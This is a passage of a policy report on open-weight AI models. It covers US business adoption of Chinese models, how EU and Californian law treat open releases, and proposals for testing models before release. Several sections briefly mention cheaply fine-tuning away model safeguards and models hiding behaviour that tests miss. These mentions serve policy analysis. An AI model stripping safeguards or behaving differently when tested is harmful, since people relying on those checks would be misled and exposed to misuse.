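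The people studied are enthusiasts who chose to join a forum about local models, so the study can explain what attracts such people but not how common they are. One researcher did all the coding, although the team discussed it regularly. The sample also ends before companies began using Chinese models on a large scale.

Companies put more weight on price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, according to a congressional report that Uren (2026) summarises. Per-token prices can mislead if the cheaper model needs more tokens to finish a task, but for one pair of models in UK AISI's hacking tests, the gap per completed task was even larger. The congressional investigators did not estimate what it costs a company to run an open model on its own hardware.

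Companies also like open models because they can adapt them. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a model for reviewing documents and moved work to it from Claude. Its technology chief said that specialising a strong open model can give good results at lower cost than ever-larger models. Harvey, a legal technology company backed by OpenAI, built its latest model on Kimi K3.

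### What OpenRouter's figures show

The best public data on the shift come from OpenRouter. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) reports a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dawn tracked the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI through the first half of 2026, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) covers only American companies. The table also uses weekly token counts, converted into percentages, from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

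| Period | Models | Users | Share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chinese open models | All | Nearly 30% | Shah |
| January 2026 | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | All | 55% | Dawn |
| June 2026 | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | All | 33% | Dawn |
| July 2026 | Chinese models | US companies | About 60% (under 10% a year earlier) | eWeek |
| August 2026 | Open-weight models, mostly Chinese | American | 60% | Uren |
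| 7–13 September 2026 | Chinese models | All | 48% | Yicai Global |
| 16–22 November 2026 | Chinese models | All | 53% | Yicai Global |

The withdrawal of Fable 5 came too late to explain most of this. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models first overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February, and the unbroken lead that Yicai Global reported in November began in early May. Even a jump in late June would be hard to attribute to the withdrawal, because Z.ai released its cheap and capable GLM-5.2 four days after the order. The withdrawal probably gave companies another reason to do what many were already doing to save money.

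OpenRouter's figures also leave out every company that runs an open model on its own servers, which is why the congressional investigators warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But the figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, or who buy access from the developer, as well. A company that uses only Claude has little need for a service that switches between models, so OpenRouter's customers are likely to be keener than most to compare prices. Nobody can tell from these figures which omission is larger.

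Token share is also a poor guide to spending. Suppose that Chinese models handle 60 of every 100 tokens and that American models cost 30 times as much per token. If a Chinese token costs one unit, customers spend 60 units on Chinese models and 1,200 on American ones, so the Chinese share of spending is below 5 per cent. If American models cost only five times as much, the Chinese share is 23 per cent. Customers can still benefit a lot from models they spend little on, because the money they save is part of the benefit. None of these figures measures whether the companies became more productive.

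### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees requested documents and briefings from three companies, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples. Many companies don't reveal which models they use, so even three detailed cases are valuable, but they can't show how typical the three companies are.

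Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb had told CNBC in July that its AI work ran mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited". Those figures and that statement could both be accurate for a company of its size. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility".

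The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built Cursor's Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, makes the Grok models, so Cursor, unlike most companies, has an in-house alternative and a commercial reason to use it.

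### Depending on Chinese developers

The committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models could be worse, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

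The comparison with a telephone network is a little misleading, because a network needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier, while Airbnb's copy of Qwen will keep running whatever Alibaba does. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash estimates that replacing its model would take six months. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing models, DoorDash could keep using the old one while its engineers worked on a replacement. But if the developer of a closed model cut off a company that needed as long to replace it, that part of the company's service could be down for six months.

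But the old model would gradually fall behind, and DoorDash would want a new one. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developers, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. They also say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state funds and subsidised computing help to cover. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study of four Chinese model families, found that nobody yet knows whether these developers can turn their popularity into a lasting business. If their owners stop accepting the losses or start charging more, the supply of new free models could end even if those already released remain available.

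A model can also reflect its maker's choices. The committees worry that Chinese models behave in ways ordinary tests may miss. Uren calls this argument "a bit handwavy", since any AI system could have hidden problems. He was more impressed by DoorDash, which treats everything its models produce as untrusted, checks downloaded files for tampering, and accepts only secure file formats. These precautions help against corrupted files and dangerous commands, but would help less against subtly slanted answers on subjects that matter to Beijing, though such answers are presumably rare in conversations about food delivery.

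The committees want the government to help build American open-weight models with public computing power, federal purchases, and lawful access to closed American models for training. They also want Chinese models out of federal systems. Uren supports the first idea because he thinks the open models from American companies such as Meta and Nvidia aren't as good as the Chinese ones. Better American models would spare companies from depending on Beijing, but they would help a foreign company that fears another order from Washington only if it could download the weights before the order came.

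There is also some risk of overstating China's position. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that Americans often base their fears of Chinese AI on a few selected examples that they treat as representative. Three case studies and token counts from one service could easily be used this way.

### Open weights and the concentration of power

Dependence on a few suppliers is a worry for society as well as for each customer. If only a few companies have the best models, they and the governments that oversee them can decide who uses AI, at what price and for which purposes. In the July open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), the signatories ask lawmakers to keep "the frontier plural" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

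Publishing weights spreads control over how people use a model. Airbnb could adapt Qwen without asking Alibaba, and no official could stop it by writing to Alibaba. But publishing weights does much less to spread the ability to make the next model. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research finding that even the most open releases fail to democratise research and development, because this work still needs computing power on the scale of a data centre. The letter's request for public computing power reflects the same problem.

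Amodei goes further and argues that openness shifts power to those with the most computing capacity. Once everyone has the same weights, the advantage goes to whoever can run the most copies. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight chips. A university with 80 chips can run 10 copies, while a cloud company with 800,000 chips can run 100,000, or 10,000 times as many. The developer of a closed model could limit how many copies the cloud company ran or refuse to serve it, but nobody can do this once the weights are public.

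Airbnb's use of Qwen is a small example of this. Alibaba earned nothing from it, while an American company supplied the servers. The letter's signatories that sell chips and cloud services may therefore gain more from open weights than the developers who publish them.

How much this matters depends on the use. A hospital that needs one copy to summarise its records is better off with public weights, however many copies a cloud company runs. Many companies can also offer the same open model, so they compete on price, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. Amodei's argument is much stronger where running many copies would itself give power, as in military planning, mass surveillance or AI research. In those cases, open weights could shift control from one company to a few others, or to a government with large data centres.

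Open-weight developers also need chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a November 2026 Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, delayed its release schedule after losing access to advanced chips in other Asian countries. The American government can't take GLM-5.2 back from people who have downloaded it, but it may be able to delay the next model by restricting Zhipu's access to chips.

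## How European and Californian law treat open models

The European Union's AI Act sets out what a developer must do before publishing an open model, at least for models offered in Europe. California's legislature passed two bills on the same subject, SB 1047 in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and SB 53 in 2025, which he signed. The European law exempts developers who release their models as open source from some duties, while the Californian bills set the same thresholds for open and closed models.

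### The duties that Europe lifts

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties fall on the "provider", usually the developer, wherever it is based and even if it charges nothing. For example, Moonshot is the provider of a model it uploads to Hugging Face.

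The most advanced models are classed as having "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The table shows what each kind of developer must do.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
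| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and the economy, and publishing a model's weights and design already makes it fairly transparent. The second reason explains why the two duties about training data still apply, since the weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on. Neither reason is about safety, so it makes sense that models subject to the safety duties are not exempt.

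### What counts as open source in Europe

The Commission's test requires less disclosure than the Open Source Initiative's. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, but need not publish the training code or a full description of the data. Many models that the initiative would call only open-weight can therefore be open source under European law.

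Many releases would fail the licence requirement. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. Mistral's Medium 3.5, whose licence has an exception based on revenue, would probably not qualify, and neither would the Chinese models whose new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate with the developer.

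Developers also lose the exemption if they make money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on their own website alongside advertisements. They can still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the free model works without either.

The guidelines allow some safety restrictions. A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and a developer may check who is downloading the model, as long as the check doesn't unfairly exclude people because of their country. The Open Source Initiative requires that a licence allow use for any purpose, so a licence that bans weapons work could meet the European guidelines but not the initiative's definition. A developer can sue someone who breaks a licence condition, but the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a person planning a biological attack.

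### How systemic risk ends the exemption

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the main provision, denies the open-source exception to every model with systemic risk.

A developer that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished. For open weights, this may be the most useful rule in the Act, because officials can learn about a model before anyone can download it. The developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. It can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

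The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. This could bring back the problem of the moving baseline, because a developer might argue that its model no longer qualifies now that others have overtaken it, even though the model is as capable of harm as before.

### A small model and a large one

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Ai2 trained the smaller version of Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12), or about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. That is just enough for the model to count as general-purpose, and about one-fortieth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Ai2 released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, so it qualifies for the exemption. The Act applies only to models released as part of a commercial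 activity. If a non-profit's release counts as one, Ai2 needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and it has already published the data itself.

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold, so Meta would owe every duty in the table even under the most permissive licence. Its actual licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, a kind of condition the Commission rules out. Because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, about three years after the model became available to download.

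Counting operations is a less reliable way to identify capable models when they learn from other models. A developer that distils a closed model must count the computation used to generate its answers, unless the resulting data is public, but not the computation used to train the closed model. An open model could therefore acquire some of a frontier model's abilities while staying below the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, but only after noticing how capable it was.

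The rules normally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so the attacker would have needed about 600 times as much to reach the threshold.

On responsibility for altered models, the Commission explains that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its risk assessment. If so, the developer of an open model with systemic risk would need to do something like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

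### What a recall can reach

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a model's risks or take the model off the market, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission says it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

For a closed model, a recall could work much as it did for Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic turned off access. For an open model, it would stop the developer from offering the official download and its own hosted version in Europe, but it would not remove copies people had already downloaded. It might also persuade European companies to switch to another model, since few would want to build a product on one the Commission had recalled.

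The threat of a fine could still make a developer more careful before it publishes a model. It should work best on companies such as Meta that earn a lot in Europe, and less well on a foreign laboratory with no office or customers there. Developers can also explicitly exclude Europe when they release a model. A European company that builds the model into a product anyway then becomes the provider and takes on the duties, although it may know very little about how the model was made.

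Some duties are a poor fit for models whose weights are already public. The European Commission expects developers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing those risks for as long as the model exists. The developer of an open model can keep assessing the risks but has little power to reduce them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

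Some ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data, according to an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than 30, but Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives that figure as the total for both sets of questions, which fits Virkkunen's account better.

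Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that Chinese companies had also received questions, but did not name them. Since most leading Chinese developers publish weights, some of the questions probably concern open models. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The open-source exemption does not remove the duty to publish one.

According to Mondaq, the safety questions also cover how developers monitor a model's use after public release. Moonshot could describe how it monitors its own hosted service, but not how it monitors downloaded copies. Nobody outside the Commission has seen how it treats such an answer, and its decision on this may matter more to open developers than any of the exemptions.

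Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that by mid-October the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents like the breach of Hugging Face, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

Open weights have made it easier for European researchers to test AI models. Researchers are testing Chinese open-weight models on their own secure machines without asking the developers for access, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The work involves the Commission's Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA needed access from the developers to test the leading American closed models. However, officials can test an open model this way only after it has been released for anyone to download.

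Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Soares (2026) reported in July, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that Meta has not signed. Meta has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions.

The Act's ban on systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, could affect open image models more directly. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that it covers general-purpose tools if they can foreseeably produce such images "without significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its bans.

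The developer of an open image model can clean the training data and train the model to refuse, two of the safeguards that the law firm lists, but it can't filter outputs or detect abuse when the model runs on someone else's laptop. If fine-tuning a model to depict a particular person counts as a "significant" modification, the developer could escape the ban, even though the harm is one of the best documented in the debate. If it doesn't count, some open image models may become hard to offer legally in Europe.

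### SB 1047 and its thresholds

California's first attempt would have covered fewer models but made their developers responsible for more. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047 in 2024 to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or comparable disasters. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines a "covered" model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The threshold for operations came from President Biden's executive order (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

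Before training such a model, a developer would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol and give the state's attorney general access to it;
- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- be able to shut the model down completely.

It would also have had to take reasonable care that the model did not cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, so it contained a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

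None of these rules mentioned whether the developer planned to publish the weights. But a developer that publishes them gives up some of the control it needs to carry out the last two duties in the list. On an early reading, a company might have needed the ability to switch off every copy of its model, which would have made open release impossible.

In response, the legislature changed the bill so that the final version required developers to shut down only models they controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". An earlier draft published by the California Legislature would have called for developers to show that a model did not come close to having a hazardous capability, even allowing for later modifications. Lawmakers weakened this to a duty of reasonable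 care. Under the final version, the state could seek a court order against a company but could sue it for damages only if its model caused critical harm, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

They also limited the original developer's responsibility for modified versions. According to the National Law Review, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would become the responsible developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would remain responsible.

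This helped companies such as Meta much less than the change to the shutdown rule. Maiwald and colleagues later estimated that undoing one safeguard could cost less than $100, while the limit was $10 million. Nearly everyone who strips the safeguards from an open model would have stayed far below that limit, so the original developer would have had to show that it had taken reasonable care. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss might have been good evidence of such care, but no company could know in advance what a court would accept.

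### How the argument became one about openness

Wiener told KQED that the harms were not science fiction, since people were already trying to attack power grids and build chemical weapons. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), he stressed that the thresholds would exempt most start-ups and said California had to act because Congress was slow. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support, judging that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi called it the best light-touch bill supporters were ever going to get.

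Opponents of the bill included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the shutdown rule and the liability for other people's modifications would damage open-source development and the universities that depend on it. Her objection to the shutdown rule largely stopped applying once the legislature limited that rule. Her objection to the liability was stronger, because the bill left the original developer responsible for cheap modifications.

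Supporters often replied that universities and start-ups would never reach the $100 million threshold. The exemption for small developers spared them the law's duties but did not protect their supply of models. A start-up that builds on Llama, for example, would not get the next model if Meta decided that publishing it was too risky.

Supporters reasonably replied that a developer who can't stop people from misusing a model after release should be more careful before releasing it. The bill would have made developers consider a risk that otherwise falls entirely on other people. It might also have stopped useful releases, depending on how strictly courts interpreted "reasonable care", which both sides could only guess at.

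The dispute also concerned future models more than existing ones. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, was trained with less than 40 per cent of the operations needed for a model to be covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to its thresholds. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether the law should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks, and warned that covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

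The reasoning behind the veto is partly convincing, because smaller, specialised models can be dangerous, such as the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied. But a law that covered those models would apply to many more open developers than SB 1047 did, so the reasoning was hardly a defence of open models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi replied that rules on use can't replace rules on development, because nobody can enforce rules on use against the users of an unsafe model. This is most obviously true when the users have the weights.

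### What SB 53 did instead

Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, to study the risks of leading models. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law also written by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the shutdown duty and the responsibility for modified versions. It mainly requires developers to publish what they do.

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Smaller companies that train such a model have to publish only basic information about it. Both large and small companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.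 The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large company.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the signed law does not require them.

SB 53 has no exemption for open models. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as much as selling access. Companies have to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but they don't have to protect weights they have published. An open developer can therefore meet every duty in the law without keeping control of its model after release.

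A company can comply with California's law without making its model much safer. It could publish a framework under which it releases weights after modest testing, then follow that framework faithfully. The law helps outsiders spot a careless plan, but doesn't let the state block the release.

### Exempting open models or treating them alike

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
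| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Allowance for open models | Fewer documents, unless there is systemic risk | Shutdown only of models the developer controls | Security duty covers only unreleased weights |
| Safeguards removed cheaply by others | Original developer should probably foresee it | Original developer responsible | No specific rule |
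| Olmo 3 7B | Two duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All duties | Not covered | Not covered |

European and Californian law differ less than they seem to, because Europe's exemption for open models only spares developers of weaker ones some paperwork. Once a model reaches the systemic-risk class, the Act treats open and closed developers alike, as California does. The White House's framework of August 2026, by contrast, excluded the most capable open models.

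The same legal duties can burden developers of open and closed models very differently. Testing a model before release is about as burdensome for an open developer as for a closed one. Monitoring users or shutting the model down is routine for a closed developer but impossible for an open one. SB 1047 led to a dispute about openness because it included duties of the second kind, and the EU may have a similar dispute if the AI Office insists on monitoring after release.

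Unlike a neutral threshold, the European Act gives an exemption to developers whose licence is really open, which discourages them from calling a model open source while restricting who can use it. But the exemption depends on the licence, not on the model's safety, so a developer who publishes a weak model with no safeguards qualifies just as one who filters the training data carefully does.

Both laws use the computing power used to train a model as a sign of danger, but it is becoming a less reliable one. Better training methods and distillation let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations, so a model that can help with a cyberattack may eventually fall below both thresholds. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, while SB 53 gives regulators no equivalent power. But someone first has to test models below the threshold to find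 out which are dangerous.

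## Proposals for governing open and closed models together

European and Californian law both require developers to assess the risks of their most powerful models, but neither specifies which test results should stop a developer from publishing the weights. Four proposals try to fill this gap. Two would base how openly a model is released on how dangerous it is, one would give American labs a reason to publish weights regularly, and one would require the same test for every sufficiently capable model.

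| | Tiered release | Risk zones | Antitrust trade | One compulsory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of advanced open-weight models | Developers of open-weight models near the frontier in a dangerous field | American labs that claim an antitrust exemption | Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| What testers measure | Danger in specific threat scenarios | The worst case after tampering, and what the release adds to existing risk | The risk of each model due for release | Cyber, biological and alignment risks |
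| Who decides | Safety institutes set thresholds and developers apply them | The developer | Independent evaluators | The government |
| What follows failure | Only vetted researchers get the weights | Staged release, or none | No release until a model passes | The government can block the release |
| Models made abroad | Same rules only if institutes agree on standards | Same rules only if the developer adopts them | No restriction, but more American competition | Same rules only by international agreement |

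### Tiered release

In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4, a closed model, might be able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledges that these benchmarks don't measure the risks Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Nobody could check whether it was, because there was no shared standard.

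Three people at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set risk thresholds with the help of specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could then make a *safety case*, a set of precise claims about a model supported by evidence and arguments. Anyone could download a model that stayed below the thresholds. If a model exceeded them but was useful to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives health data only to approved users. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that doesn't give them the weights.

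A small developer would have to pay for tests, check applicants and maintain the sandbox, and Meta could afford this far more easily. Özcan and colleagues accept that the work needs continuing investment and expect developers who believe in openness to provide it. It might be better for universities or safety institutes to run one access programme for many small developers.

Some models may also never qualify for open release, which could leave most of the world without them. Özcan and colleagues concede this and think keeping them closed may be the safest course. They hope that better safeguards will eventually make more capable models safe to publish, but TAR, one of the methods they call promising, has done badly in outside tests of its tamper resistance.

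### Risk zones

The second proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a company that makes and publishes the GLM frontier models. It is guidance for developers and is not backed by a regulator.

A developer that follows the framework first runs a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, extended to cover other ways of altering a model, such as editing the weights directly. It then estimates the marginal risk of the release. If its model exceeds the closed frontier, the developer should also bring in outside auditors, while a model well below the frontier needs only simpler checks.

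The thresholds for open models should be stricter than for closed ones, because a release gives every kind of attacker access at once. Few people can fine-tune a very large model, but a professional team can remove its safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society can cope with an attack. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable later, once defenders have improved their systems.

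These judgements put the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if others alter the model.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or widens it in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, hosting platforms and defenders have to limit the damage.

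The obvious weakness is that developers grade their own models. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement, like the one OpenAI made about gpt-oss, instead of a separate pass mark for each factor. This is reasonable, since no single score captures how well a country's hospitals could withstand an attack, but it leaves a company under commercial pressure a lot of room to choose yellow over red. Outside audits would help, although the company would still decide.

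The framework's baseline also shifts over time, because the framework covers only models near the current frontier. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Their red lines, taken from a companion framework, should also help if they stay fixed.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, starts from a different concern, that American companies publish too few good open models. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5 per cent. The memo attributes the gap partly to irregular American releases, which businesses find hard to plan around.

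American labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems. In the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that any lab claiming the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

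*Beyond the Binary* and the Z.ai framework limit what developers may publish, whereas this trade would require some of them to publish. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, a 2025 paper, goes further and would require frontier labs to release models, but only small ones. These would be safer to publish but could hardly compete with Kimi K3.

The Manhattan Institute wants models that are good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. It thinks such models are possible, although the range is narrow. In cybersecurity the range may be very narrow, since a model that programs well enough to win customers will probably be good at hacking too. A fixed release schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models, since failing one would delay a release that businesses were counting on.

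Another objection is that the exemption would help the largest companies most. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a competitor's model meets it. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to theft and security threats, so that labs could warn each other about fake accounts but couldn't agree on when to release models.

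The labs might not accept the trade either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation in April 2026 without such an exemption, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. If those guidelines reassure the labs' lawyers, an exemption will be worth much less to them.

### One compulsory test

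Anthropic wants the government to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights, as Dario Amodei argued in his July reply to the open letter. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whatever they decide about the weights, and that Congress should make the assessments permanent and mandatory, before and after release.

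Critics see this as a way for large companies to protect themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the fear of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules make it harder for competitors to release models. AI Central's *Cui Bono* observes that testing, chip controls and action against distillation all fit Anthropic's commercial interests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of the labs' views on safety are genuine, but notes that cheaper rivals threaten their business.

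A company can benefit from a good rule, so its motives don't determine whether the test is worthwhile. Closed developers would have to take the test too, often first, because they usually have the most capable models. But their commercial interest is a good reason not to let them set the pass mark.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, raised a more practical objection in August, saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This is a fair criticism of a numerical threshold written into statute, but less so of a duty to take tests that an agency keeps up to date. Flexible thresholds, however, require developers to trust whoever can change them. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early critic of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would apply rules like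 California's SB 53 nationwide. The critic accepted that the bill wouldn't end open source but opposed it because the regulator could move the thresholds.

The agency would also need enough staff to finish its evaluations on time, because a result that arrives after release is nearly useless for an open model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses the deadline.

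The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, few enough for the government to test their models itself. Government testing would spare small developers the cost but, like SB 1047, would not protect their access to the open models they build on. According to AI Central, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House in July on behalf of 179 start-ups, arguing that they need access to foreign open models to stay in business.

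### One model under four sets of rules

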